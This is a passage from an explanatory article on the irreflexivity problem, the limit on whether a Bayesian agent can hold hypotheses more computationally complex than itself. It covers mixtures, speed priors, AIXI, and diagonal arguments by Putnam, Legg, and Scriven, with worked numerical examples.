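# The irreflexivity problem: can an agent hold hypotheses more computationally complex than itself?

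## What the irreflexivity problem says

The irreflexivity problem is a limit on which descriptions of the world a reasoning agent can hold as hypotheses. It concerns Bayesian agents, which start with a list of possible descriptions, give each a weight, and adjust the weights as observations come in. Such an agent has to compute with every description on its list, so running the agent takes more computing than running any one description. If the world contains the agent itself, or another system that predicts the agent, an exact description of that world may need at least as much computing as the agent performs, in which case it can't be on the list. The problem belongs to agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and action. The argument in its present form comes largely from the researcher Vanessa Kosoy.

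Every evening, a farm's weather program spends one second on each of a thousand rules for how rain and soil might behave, averages the results and prints a chance of rain. The run takes about seventeen minutes. The farmer then connects the program to the irrigation, so that the valves open overnight whenever the printed chance is below 30 percent, and asks the program to forecast how damp the soil will be. Because dampness now depends on the printout, an exact rule for the soil has to reproduce the printout. That takes seventeen minutes, but each rule gets only one second. If the farmer gives the exact rule seventeen minutes, the evening run grows to about thirty-four minutes. An exact rule for the soil under the new program then needs about thirty-four minutes, more than the seventeen allowed.

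If the program in this example forecasts rain well, the soil is damp nearly every morning, because either it rains or the valves open. The program can easily hold the rule "the soil is always damp", which takes very little compute. So an agent can sometimes hold a good hypothesis about a world that contains it. The problem arises when no rule that takes less compute gives the same probabilities as the full computation.

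### Hypotheses, priors and mixtures

A hypothesis is a complete rule for the world that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, based on everything that has happened so far, including the agent's own actions. "The soil is damp on Mondays" is not a hypothesis in this sense because it doesn't cover the other six days. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses that the agent gives some weight before it has seen anything, and the prior is the assignment of those weights, which add up to one. Every class leaves something out. In the 2025 post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb traces this to the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out a learner that does well on every conceivable problem, so an agent cannot treat all worlds as equally likely, or even all of them as possible.

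The agent predicts with the weighted average of its hypotheses, the mixture. If the hypotheses are h₁, h₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the mixture M gives a sequence of observations x the probability

M(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + …

To forecast the next observation, the agent divides the probability that M gives to the sequence including that observation by the probability that M gives to the sequence so far. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which hypotheses that gave high probability to what happened gain weight and the others lose it. A hypothesis that starts with weight zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees, because updating only multiplies each hypothesis's current weight.

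A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true world positive weight, however small. Learning theorists then call the setting realizable. If the true world is not in the class of hypotheses, they call the setting nonrealizable, and statisticians call the prior misspecified. The phrase "grain of truth" also names an older puzzle about several agents who learn about one another. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes this puzzle as the search for a large class of policies that admits a grain of truth, and cites several impossibility results.

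Irreflexivity is only one source of nonrealizability. For example, the farm's program might lack the true rule because nobody thought of it, and a better programmer could then add it to the list. But if the true rule takes more computation to run than the whole program, adding it changes the program, which in turn changes the rule that is needed.

### Two kinds of complexity

"Complexity" has two meanings here, and the argument fails if it switches between them. The description complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest program that produces it and then halts. Its computational complexity is the time or memory needed to produce it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) applies description complexity to agents inside a simulated world. The choice of programming language changes this measure by at most a fixed constant, and running time does not affect it.

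A three-line program can run for a billion years. Suppose the first line sets a number to zero, the second scrambles the number 2⁸⁵ times by a fixed recipe, and the third prints its last digit. At a billion scrambles a second, the second line takes about 1.2 billion years, unless someone finds a shortcut through the recipe. The program that describes the digit is short, but computing the digit this way takes far too long to be practical. By contrast, the shortest program for a table of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits long, since it has to contain the table, yet looking up any one toss takes almost no time.

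Gelb states the irreflexivity problem as the claim that an agent cannot "specify a hypothesis that has greater computational complexity than itself". This claim is about hypotheses in a form that the agent can use for prediction, since an agent can easily write down a hypothesis more complex than itself. The three-line program is an example for any agent that will not last a billion years. Similarly, the farm's program could store a copy of its own source code on the same disk, but it could not run the copy to the end inside one of its own one-second slots.

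The distinction matters because the best-known priors depend only on program length. In the spirit of Occam's razor, they give most weight to worlds with short programs, however long those programs take to run. As Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, such programs can use any amount of computing or never halt. A prior of this kind is easy to define, but no real machine can predict with it.

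### What a mixture guarantees

One guarantee for mixtures holds whether or not the true world is in the class. It uses log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. If a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the penalty is log₂(1/p) bits, which is zero when p is 1, one bit when p is one half, and infinite when p is 0. Probabilities multiply along a sequence and logarithms turn products into sums, so the total loss over a sequence x is log₂(1/P(x)), where P(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence.

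Let h be any hypothesis in the class and w its weight. On every sequence, the total loss of the mixture exceeds the total loss of h by at most log₂(1/w) bits. The proof takes two lines:

M(x) ≥ w·h(x), because M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative and w·h(x) is one of them.

Hence log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/h(x)) + log₂(1/w).

Suppose an agent holds two hypotheses about rain. Under the "wet spell" hypothesis, with weight 1/4, it rains each day with probability 0.9; under the "toss-up" hypothesis, with weight 3/4, the probability is 0.5. It then rains four days running. The wet-spell hypothesis assigned this a probability of about 0.656 and loses 0.61 bits. The toss-up hypothesis assigned it 0.0625 and loses 4 bits. The mixture assigned it about 0.211 and loses 2.25 bits, which is 1.64 more than the better hypothesis. The bound on this excess is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it keeps raining every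 day, the excess approaches 2 bits but never exceeds it. For the farm's program, with a thousand rules of equal weight, the extra loss from not knowing in advance which rule is best is at most just under 10 bits over its entire working life.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves a bound of this form for a much larger class of hypotheses, where a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe has weight 2^(−K). Its advantage over the mixture is at most K bits, plus a constant when the description may draw on another forecaster's predictions. The proof uses the same two steps.

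The argument does not refer to the true world, so it holds on sequences that no hypothesis in the class would generate, and even in a world that does the opposite of what the agent predicts. But it guarantees the mixture's performance only relative to the best hypothesis in the class, so if that hypothesis forecasts badly, the mixture may too.

In the realizable case, h can be the truth itself. On average, no forecaster beats the true probabilities at any step, so the mixture's expected excess loss is never negative. These excesses add up to at most log₂(1/w) however long the run, so they converge to zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962, the merging of opinions theorem. If the prior has a grain of truth, then with probability one the largest gap between the agent's forecast and the true probability, over all events in the whole remaining future, shrinks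 to zero.

An agent loses this guarantee when its class does not contain the true world. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, notes that once a Bayesian forecaster has come close to the truth in the theorem's sense, its forecasts are reliable arbitrarily far ahead, whereas guarantees for the unrealizable setting usually cover only the near future. An agent needs the distant forecasts to plan. Gelb notes that even when the theorem applies, convergence covers only what happens while the agent keeps to its policy, and its beliefs about what would have happened under a different policy can stay wrong forever.

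### Where the problem comes from

Gelb seems to have been the first to use the name in this sense, in a 2025 post, though an earlier use in a talk or forum comment could easily have gone unnoticed. Gelb thanks Kosoy for suggestions on the post, so Kosoy may have suggested the name. It presumably comes from logic, where a relation is irreflexive if nothing has that relation to itself. For example, "taller than" is irreflexive because nothing is taller than itself. Here the relation would be having something as a hypothesis.

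Kosoy made the argument before it had this name. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast, she said in passing that an agent cannot have a perfect model of itself. When Filan asked why not, she gave two reasons. An agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour may do the opposite. And an agent that works with a whole space of hypotheses has a higher computational complexity than the hypotheses do, so it is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Later in the conversation she described the consequence as a dogma. Because all of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses have low computational complexity, the agent assigns probability one to the world having low computational complexity, which in her view is false. She added that Bayesian reasoning is not generally guaranteed to converge outside the realizable case. Some results survive if the world is ergodic, which means roughly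 that it settles into a steady statistical state, but she did not think that was realistic.

Kosoy described the core of this problem four years before the interview, in the introduction to her paper on incomplete models. She remarked that a forecaster's computational complexity is always greater than that of every model in its class, but did not prove it because the paper sets computational complexity aside.

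Others had met the same obstacle in the theory of AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI holds every computable world as a hypothesis, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions that maximise its expected total reward, as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explains. No computer can run AIXI, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than the worlds it reasons about.

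AIXI therefore does not consider any world that contains a second AIXI. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) called this a fundamental flaw in the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning, because the real world does contain systems as powerful as the learner. In their account, the flaw arises because working out what an environment does takes more computing power than the environment has.

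A commenter on the forum post *World-models containing self-models* pointed out that Solomonoff induction, the predictor inside AIXI, is not in its own hypothesis class, and neither is the obvious version with bounded resources. The difficulty therefore does not depend on AIXI's infinite powers. Adding more power does not solve it in any simple way either. Kusum points out that if the predictor is given a deterministic oracle, a device that answers questions no computer can answer, and the hypotheses can use the oracle too, the best predictor for the enlarged class is again more than the oracle can compute.

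How much this matters to a learner is less clear. A commenter on Gelb's post asked when an exact simulation is necessary for learning at all, and gave an example where it isn't. Suppose a learner knows that an unknown function on networks of points and lines is one of two. One gives the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, and the other gives the size of the largest group in which no points are joined. As far as anyone knows, both are infeasible to compute for large networks. Yet the learner can identify the function by asking for a single value, that of a network of n points all joined to each other, for which the first function gives n and the second gives 1. Another contributor accepted the example but thought it mostly immaterial, because outside contrived cases a class of hypotheses is rarely feasible to learn if the hypotheses are infeasible to evaluate,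 and a class that is feasible to learn is most unlikely to contain an exact description of the universe.

Both remarks seem right, but they leave two questions open. When does an agent do worse because its hypothesis class lacks the true world? And in those cases, what can it still achieve?

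## An agent that must run every hypothesis it holds

The simplest way to predict with a mixture is to run every hypothesis on the history and take the weighted average of their predictions. An agent with 1,000 hypotheses that each take a million steps needs a billion steps for every prediction, which takes one second on a machine that runs a billion steps per second. If its hypotheses are all the 20-bit programs, it has 2²⁰ of them, a little over a million. At a million steps each, a prediction takes about 10¹² steps, or about 17 minutes. With all 40-bit programs, it would take about 35 years.

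The agent can also fix its total budget and shrink the time each hypothesis gets. With 10¹² steps, it can run every 20-bit program for about a million steps, or every 30-bit program for about 930. Either way, every hypothesis runs for far less time than the agent itself.

### Computable versions of AIXI

Hutter ran into this factor when he looked for a computable version of AIXI. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes the best conceivable result as an agent that takes at most t steps per cycle of action and observation and is at least as intelligent as every program with the same limit. Hutter considered c·t steps per cycle, for some constant c, a more realistic goal. His agent runs all programs of up to l bits for t steps each and uses the best output, so c is 2^l. With programs of up to 20 bits, the agent is about a million times slower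 than the programs it chooses among.

These programs are policies, which choose actions, whereas the hypotheses in a mixture describe worlds, but the gap has the same cause. To pick the best output, the agent also has to know how reliable each policy's estimate of its own performance is. The algorithm in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* is therefore guaranteed to match only policies that can be proved, in a proof of limited length, never to overestimate their performance. Searching through proofs of up to P bits takes on the order of P²·2^P steps before the agent does anything, or about 10³⁴ steps for 100-bit proofs, which are very short.

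Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, keeps every program on the list but gives the slow ones less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own. In the variant, a string of observations x has the weight

S(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x) over all programs p that print x,

where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. A 20-bit program that takes a million steps adds almost the same amount as a 30-bit program that takes a thousand, since ten extra bits cost a factor of 1,024. Schmidhuber's version penalises length more heavily, with 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|), up to a constant factor.

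The variant predicts well on any sequence that some program prints in polynomial time, meaning that the time to print n bits grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Its errors on such a sequence grow only with the logarithm of n. Schmidhuber's prior does equally well on these sequences, though Filan and colleagues could not settle whether it also works in random worlds. The methods in the paper take exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. No polynomial-time method can closely approximate either prior, and Filan and colleagues remark that this is because both priors succeed on all polynomial-time sequences.

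Predicting with Schmidhuber's prior takes less computation when the world is easy to compute. If a program prints the world's first n bits in polynomial time, the next prediction takes polynomial time too. But the exponent in the proven bound is about four higher, so in a world that takes n² steps the predictor may take around n⁶. An older method by Vladimir Vovk fixes the time limit in advance and assumes that the first n observations depend on only about log n bits of the world's program. This leaves few enough candidate programs for a predictor to run them all in polynomial time. The same predictor fails in many worlds with a larger polynomial time limit.

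### What a positive weight implies

All these figures belong to particular methods, and someone might find a cheaper way to compute the same mixture. Another argument works for any method. Suppose the world is deterministic, so that it produces one fixed sequence of bits, and the agent's prior gives this sequence weight w. The mixture M then gives the first n bits a probability of at least w, however large n is. This probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to each bit in turn. Every time M gave the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product fell by at least half, and later factors cannot raise it again because none exceeds 1. If this happened k times in the first n bits, then

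w ≤ M(first n bits) ≤ (1/2)^k, and so k ≤ log₂(1/w).

If the true sequence has weight 2⁻²⁰, the agent can be wrong in this way at most 20 times, however long it runs.

Suppose the agent gives weight 1/4 to each of four sequences: all ones, all zeros, 101010… and 11001100…, the last of which is the true one. Three of the four begin with a one, so the mixture gives the true first bit probability 3/4. It gives the true second bit probability 2/3 and the true third bit 1/2, after which only the true sequence is left. The product 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 is 1/4, the true sequence's initial weight. Only the third bit had a probability of 1/2 or less, and the bound allows two such bits.

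The agent's own predictor can be turned into a program for the world. The program runs the predictor once on the history and outputs the more probable bit, or a one if there is a tie. In the example it errs only on the third bit, so one stored correction makes it exact. If the true sequence has weight 2⁻²⁰, the program needs at most 20 corrections, and if they all fall within the first billion rounds, about 600 bits are enough to store them. So for every deterministic world with positive weight, some program computes each next bit from the history with one run of the agent's predictor and a look-up in a finite list.

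A world whose next bit takes substantially more computing than this therefore has weight zero. This is an exact form of irreflexivity, and it doesn't assume that the agent runs its hypotheses one at a time. It is weaker than it may look in two ways. The corrections exist, but the agent can't know them in advance, and the last one may come arbitrarily late. The program also needs the history as input. Without the history, it would have to run the predictor a million times to produce the millionth bit.

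*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses the same halving to explain why Solomonoff's predictor makes few errors, since every error eliminates half of the programs. Hutter could prove only a much weaker bound for AIXI, which treats each prediction as an action and learns from the reward, because each error may eliminate as few as one program. AIXI might therefore make on the order of a million errors on a sequence generated by a 20-bit program. He suspected that the true number of errors is proportional to the length of the program, but he had only weak arguments for this.

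In a random world, no finite list of corrections makes the predictor exact, because its probabilities approach the true ones without necessarily reaching them. The log-loss bound still limits how often they are far off, on average, because the mixture's expected excess loss over the true probabilities totals at most log₂(1/w) bits. By Pinsker's inequality, each round in which the mixture's probability for the next bit is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.029 bits to this total. If the true world has weight 2⁻²⁰, there are on average at most about 690 such rounds. In all the others, one run of the agent's predictor gives the true probability to within 0.1. A world whose probabilities are too hard for the agent to approximate in this way cannot have positive weight.

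The argument gives a low-compute program for what happens along the path the agent takes, but not for the complete rule, which also covers what would have happened on every other path. An agent with two possible actions has about a billion possible action sequences over 30 rounds, and even in a deterministic world each sequence may need its own list of corrections.

### When a mixture costs less than its parts

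Some mixtures take far less computation than their hypotheses would take if run separately. Context tree weighting predicts each bit from the few bits before it. Each hypothesis contains a tree that specifies how far back to look in each situation. For example, a tree might stop at the last bit if that was a one, but include the bit before it if it was a zero. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits. Because the trees share branches, the method can keep one running average at each node instead of running every hypothesis separately, and a new bit changes only the six averages along the current path.

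The positive-weight argument still applies here, because it makes no assumption about the method, and the saving requires a narrow class of hypotheses. Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, notes that such classes often degenerate when the world is deterministic, and may then contain only periodic sequences. This happens with the five-bit trees because five bits form only 32 patterns, so one of them soon recurs. If the last five bits determine the next one, the sequence repeats from then on.

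An agent that gives every bit probability 1/2 is an extreme case. Its prior equals a uniform average over all infinite bit sequences, nearly all of which no program can print, yet each prediction takes almost no computation. But each sequence has weight zero, because the average gives its first n bits a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The agent also learns nothing, so after a million ones in a row it still gives the next one a probability of 1/2.

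For an agent that has to act, the computation required can change in the other direction. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that when some actions are irreversible, even approximating the best policy for a mixture is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. It remains NP-hard when the agent holds only a few hypotheses and all of them are deterministic, so the difficulty doesn't come from running many hypotheses.

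### The "dogmatic belief"

Kosoy said on AXRP that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" in a world of low computational complexity. She was describing the effect of giving zero weight to every world that is more computationally complex. A prior over several priors doesn't remove the belief because, as Kosoy observed, the agent can average those priors into a single distribution, and its limited computing power bounds the complexity of that distribution too.

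The belief is about the rule behind the probabilities, and an agent can hold it while expecting very complex observations. The fair-coin agent is certain that the rule is about as simple as a rule can be. It is also certain that the sequence it will see is uncomputable, because there are only countably many programs and the sequences they print together have probability zero. It rules out any pattern that a more powerful computer could use to predict the bits better than chance. So "dogmatic" seems a fair word for the belief if "the world" means the rule rather than the observations.

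### From learning to simulation

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy considers agents that act and starts from what they can learn. A prior is learnable, roughly, if the agent ends up doing almost as well as if it had known from the start which hypothesis was true, whichever one that is. If a feasible agent, meaning one that runs in a realistic amount of time, can learn a prior, then every hypothesis in that prior has a feasible policy that is nearly optimal for it, since the agent is already following one. Kosoy adds that a hypothesis with such a policy is usually feasible to simulate as well. If so, the agent's prior contains only worlds that are feasible to simulate, and nobody can assume that the true world is among them.

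Kosoy explains the "usually" in a footnote. Finding a good policy tends to be much harder than running a simulation, so when the policy is feasible, the simulation normally is too. Kosoy's example is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a world that moves between hidden states that the agent observes only indirectly. A computer can simulate a POMDP in polynomial time, but finding an approximately optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory.

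She also allows for "degenerate cases", in which the best policy is easy although the simulation is hard. One example would be a machine with a lever that pays out a coin at every pull and a screen that shows the digits of some enormous calculation. The best policy is to keep pulling the lever, and an agent can learn this without predicting any of the digits. Cases a little like this may be fairly common, since much of what happens around an agent doesn't affect its payoff. But if the agent's hypotheses are complete rules, each must still give probabilities for what the screen shows.

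### Identifying a hypothesis and predicting with it

Vinayak Pathak, the commenter who asked when a learner needs an exact simulation, gave a different kind of exception. One of his two candidate functions gives the size of the largest clique in a graph, or network, meaning the largest set of points that are all joined to each other. The other gives the size of the largest independent set, in which no two points are joined. A learner can tell the functions apart with a single query on a graph whose points are all joined. Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning must depend on some measure of the whole class of hypotheses, not on the complexity of the individual ones.

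The query works because the learner picks a graph for which both answers are obvious. Suppose the learner finds out from the query that the labels are clique sizes, and the next graph has 10,000 points joined in no particular pattern. The learner knows the correct rule but has no practical way to work out the label, because every known method takes far too long on some large graphs. A Bayesian mixture of the two functions has the same problem before and after the query. Irreflexivity therefore limits prediction even when the learner has identified the true hypothesis.

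The learner's ability to choose the question also matters. Suppose the world instead supplies large random graphs in which each pair of points is joined with probability 1/2. Clique sizes and independent-set sizes then follow the same distribution, because swapping the joined and unjoined pairs turns one into the other. Unless the learner can do the hard computation, it can infer very little from a label about which function produced it.

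The reply to Pathak under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, which appears to be Kosoy's, requires that people be able to specify the hypothesis class in practice, meaning they can build the learner without already knowing nearly everything about the universe. Designers use learning algorithms because they lack that knowledge, or because writing it all in by hand would take too much work. The class therefore has to be extremely broad and mostly uninformative, so according to the reply, a learnable one probably couldn't include the exact truth. The reply offers no theorem for this judgement about which classes people can build, but it seems reasonable, and where prediction is the goal, the positive-weight argument supplies a proof.

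### How far efficient prediction reaches

There may be too many worlds to search even if each one takes much less computation to run than the agent. For example, a world might use a fast encryption routine to stretch a secret 128-bit key into an endless stream of bits. Each key corresponds to one short, fast program. A mixture that gives all the keys equal weight would err at most 128 times, but in its simplest form it runs about 3.4 × 10³⁸ programs for every prediction, and no feasible shortcut exists if the encryption is sound.

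Earlier research had shown that efficient prediction is possible for most sources of data if and only if there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Most of cryptography depends on such functions. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, show that a shortcut would exist for every efficient source if a computer could efficiently approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. This would be possible if the problems in the class NP were easy on average.

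Under that assumption, their algorithm predicts any source that a random program of s bits generates within time t. If the number of rounds is at least a constant times s/(ε²δ), then in a randomly chosen round the prediction is within ε of the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 1,000-bit program with ε and δ both at 0.1, this takes on the order of a million rounds. The algorithm needs t in advance, and its running time is polynomial in t^(1/δ), which here is t¹⁰. The guarantee therefore leaves the predictor far slower than the sources it predicts, even under an assumption that would undermine most cryptography.

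Kosoy's recent work aims at narrower classes. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) lists three requirements for a predictor: it should run efficiently, have a strong proven bound on its mistakes, and become nearly perfect on rich classes of deterministic sequences. Solomonoff induction fails the first requirement because no computer can run it. Deep learning is efficient and predicts text very well, but researchers can prove little about its mistakes. Context tree weighting fails the third requirement.

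Kosoy's own predictors meet a form of all three requirements for sequences with a simple internal structure. One example is the Thue–Morse sequence, 01101001…, in which the bit at position i is a one if the binary form of i contains an odd number of ones. The sequence never becomes periodic, yet an automaton with two states can compute any bit from its position. On the first n bits of such a sequence, the number of mistakes made by the simplest predictor in her first paper grows at most as (log n)². In the third paper, she restricts the class in a different way and obtains a predictor whose running time, on suitably structured sequences, is close to proportional to their length. She leaves open whether a predictor must give up some richness to be this efficient or whether better techniques could avoid the trade-off.

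## A world that does the opposite of what the agent predicts

If a program can compute an agent's predictions, a slightly longer program can generate a world that contradicts them at every step. Suppose the world produces one bit at a time, and the agent gives a probability for each possible value of the next bit. The longer program runs the agent's predictor on the bits so far and outputs the less likely bit. If both bits have probability 1/2, it outputs a one.

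An agent starts with two equally weighted hypotheses. One gives every bit a 0.9 probability of being a one, and the other gives it a 0.1 probability. The agent therefore gives a one probability 0.5, and the world breaks the tie by outputting a one. The agent then gives another one probability 0.82, so the world outputs a zero. The two observations cancel, so the weights are equal again and the cycle repeats. The world that contradicts the agent is therefore 101010…, a very simple pattern. The agent's log loss is 1 bit on every one and about 2.47 bits on every zero, so it does worse than if it had learned nothing and given every bit probability 1/2.

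### Why this world has weight zero

Any agent gives each bit of the world that contradicts it a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step. Suppose this world were in the hypothesis class with weight 2⁻²⁰. As a hypothesis, it predicts its own bits with certainty and loses nothing, so by the bound on mixtures the agent's total loss could never exceed 20 bits. But after 21 steps the agent has lost at least 21 bits. Any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction after some number of steps, so the weight must be zero. The loss bound and the choice of the less likely bit both appear in Tom Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), a critical survey of universal prediction.

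Given the history, computing each step of the contradicting world takes one run of the agent's predictor and one comparison. That is hardly more than the most computationally complex deterministic worlds that can have positive weight, which take one run and a finite list of corrections. If the agent's forecast already controls something in the world, as the printout does on the farm, the world needs no second copy of the predictor, because a switch can make the comparison.

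The agent's designer could add 101010… to the class, giving each of the three hypotheses weight 1/3. The new agent predicts this sequence well, with a total loss of at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, but it has a new contradicting world. The agent first predicts a one with probability 2/3, so the new world starts with a zero, which eliminates the added hypothesis. The full sequence is 01101010…, and adding it to the class would produce a third agent with its own contradicting world. Even an agent that held the whole infinite series of such worlds would have a contradicting world, if a program could still compute its predictions.

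If the agent runs its hypotheses separately, adding each contradicting world roughly doubles its running time, as in the farm example. After ten additions it is about a thousand times slower. A better method reuses the old mixture's forecast, which the new agent has to compute anyway, so each addition requires little more than a comparison and a weighted average. The new agent's hypotheses still don't include the world that contradicts its own predictions, even though computing that world takes only one more comparison than running the agent.

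### Putnam and Legg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a "degree of confirmation", a formula for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam set two conditions on such a formula. First, if the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability of the pattern's next instance should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, the formula should be computable, or at least people should be able to compute how many more confirming instances would raise the probability above 1/2.

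Sterkenburg's earlier paper, *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), explains why no formula meets both conditions. Suppose each object in a row is red exactly when the formula gives red a probability of at most 1/2. If the formula is computable, so is this pattern, yet the formula never gives what comes next a probability above 1/2. Putnam concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

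Putnam's example of a pattern was a law under which the objects in prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that existing scientific methods could establish such a law, so an adequate formula should be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would take this law seriously, and that he would consider only laws in which each object depends on a fixed number of objects just before it. This restriction avoids the contradiction, but it leaves only a narrow class of laws. A computable formula can learn every law in that class, and the pattern that contradicts the formula falls outside it.

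Putnam preferred a method that relies on scientists to propose theories and accepts the earliest proposal that fits all the data. This method settles on the true theory if somebody ever proposes it. As Sterkenburg argues, relying on proposals gives it no real advantage over a Bayesian method, which can also add hypotheses as people propose them. If a fixed computable rule generates the proposals for either method, the diagonal argument applies again.

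Putnam's argument concerns computability, the extreme case of computational complexity. It sets no limits on running time or program length, so it does not distinguish fast predictors from slow ones. Allowing uncomputable predictors does not end the argument. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so no program can compute its predictions. *Solomonoff Induction* proves that no program can even approach them steadily from below. If one could, a world could output ones until the estimate for another one passed 1/2, then output a single zero and start again. This world would be computable, yet the predictor's estimates would never settle. Sterkenburg adds that the argument recurs at every higher level of a standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

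Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) uses the same construction to show how complex a powerful predictor must be. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program, and the predictors have unlimited time. The contradicting sequence can be generated by running the predictor and reversing its output, so every predictor fails on some sequence whose program is only slightly longer than its own. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must therefore have at least about n bits itself. For n = 1,000, a predictor of about 1,021 bits is enough. Both figures hold up to a fixed constant.

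This limit applies to whole classes of sequences. For a single sequence, the predictor can be much simpler than the world. For example, a predictor that always predicts zero eventually learns any sequence that is all zeros after some point, however long and irregular its beginning.

Legg remarks that the argument also applies to the time needed per bit, because reversing a bit takes almost no time. In another of his results, a short but very slow predictor eventually learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. To predict bit n + 1, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. Predicting the 41st bit takes about 5 × 10²⁴ steps, or 150 million years at a billion steps a second. A program barely longer than this predictor generates a world that contradicts it, but that world takes too long to compute to be among those the predictor learns.

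### Whether predictor and avoider can both finish

The philosopher Michael Scriven made a similar argument about people. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he imagined someone who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he gets. This avoider knows the predictor's data and has time to repeat the predictor's calculation before he chooses. He works out any prediction the data imply and chooses something else, so the data imply either a false prediction or none.

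Ordinary self-defeating forecasts fail because people hear them, so a forecaster can avoid this by keeping them secret. Secrecy doesn't help against Scriven's avoider. Reversing the prediction doesn't help either, because the avoider copies whatever the final prediction is. Scriven thought a computer could do the same, since programmers could easily give it the motive. He accepted that an avoider with n options can be sure of defeating at most n − 1 predictors. If the avoider can only turn left or right and two predictors disagree, one of them will be correct.

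David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in this argument, which is that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time to finish their calculations. How much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose that each simulates the other step by step. If the avoider takes a billion steps, the predictor needs more than a billion, but then the avoider needs more than the predictor took. Shortcuts would change the numbers, but the premise would still be false. If both finished, with true data and no errors, the prediction would be correct because the predictor had finished and false because the avoider had.

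So the predictor and the avoider can't both finish their calculations. If the predictor finishes, the avoider has to choose without knowing the prediction, and the prediction comes true. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. For any avoider, some predictor has enough time to finish, and for any predictor, some avoider does, but it doesn't follow that one avoider could defeat every predictor. Scriven could stipulate an avoider with no time limit, but then a predictor could have no limit either, and the two would calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

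The disagreement is smaller than Scriven's title suggests. He compared his result to Gödel's theorem, which gives each formal system of a certain type its own unprovable formula, not a single formula that no system can prove. Similarly, he wrote, learning more about a person makes new predictions possible but also gives rise to new impossible ones. Lewis and Richardson accept that every possible predictor has some avoider it can't predict. They reject only the stronger claim that there is a single avoider no possible predictor can predict.

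If a world always does the opposite of what one agent predicts, a second agent with slightly more time can predict every bit of it by running the first agent and reversing its forecast. Each agent therefore misses some worlds that take a little longer to compute than its own predictions, but an agent with enough extra time can predict any of them. Toby Ord and Tien Kieu make the corresponding point about computability in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*. The diagonal argument produces a contradiction only if a type of machine can compute its own diagonal function, and a more powerful machine can compute the diagonal function of a weaker one without contradiction.

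A faster computer doesn't help the agent if its forecasts feed directly into the world. The avoider can then read each forecast and do the opposite, without duplicating the agent's computation. Speeding up the agent only makes the forecast available earlier. Because the world's computation includes the agent's, the avoider can always respond to the forecast.

Kosoy concluded more broadly on AXRP that if our environment contains agents that predict us, we cannot predict them, because otherwise we would run into a paradox. This seems too strong as a general rule, since the paradox arises only if an agent would act on a prediction to make it false. Two agents that always press the left button, for example, can predict each other with almost no computation.

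### Forecasts that remain true after the world reacts

Forecasters can do much better if the world reacts gradually. Suppose a radio station announces the probability p of a traffic jam on a bridge. Some drivers stay away when p is high, so the true probability becomes 0.8 − 0.5p. If the station announces 0.8, the probability falls to 0.4, and if it announces 0.4, the probability is 0.6. But the station can solve p = 0.8 − 0.5p and announce the solution, 0.8/1.5 or about 0.533, which is still correct after drivers have heard it.

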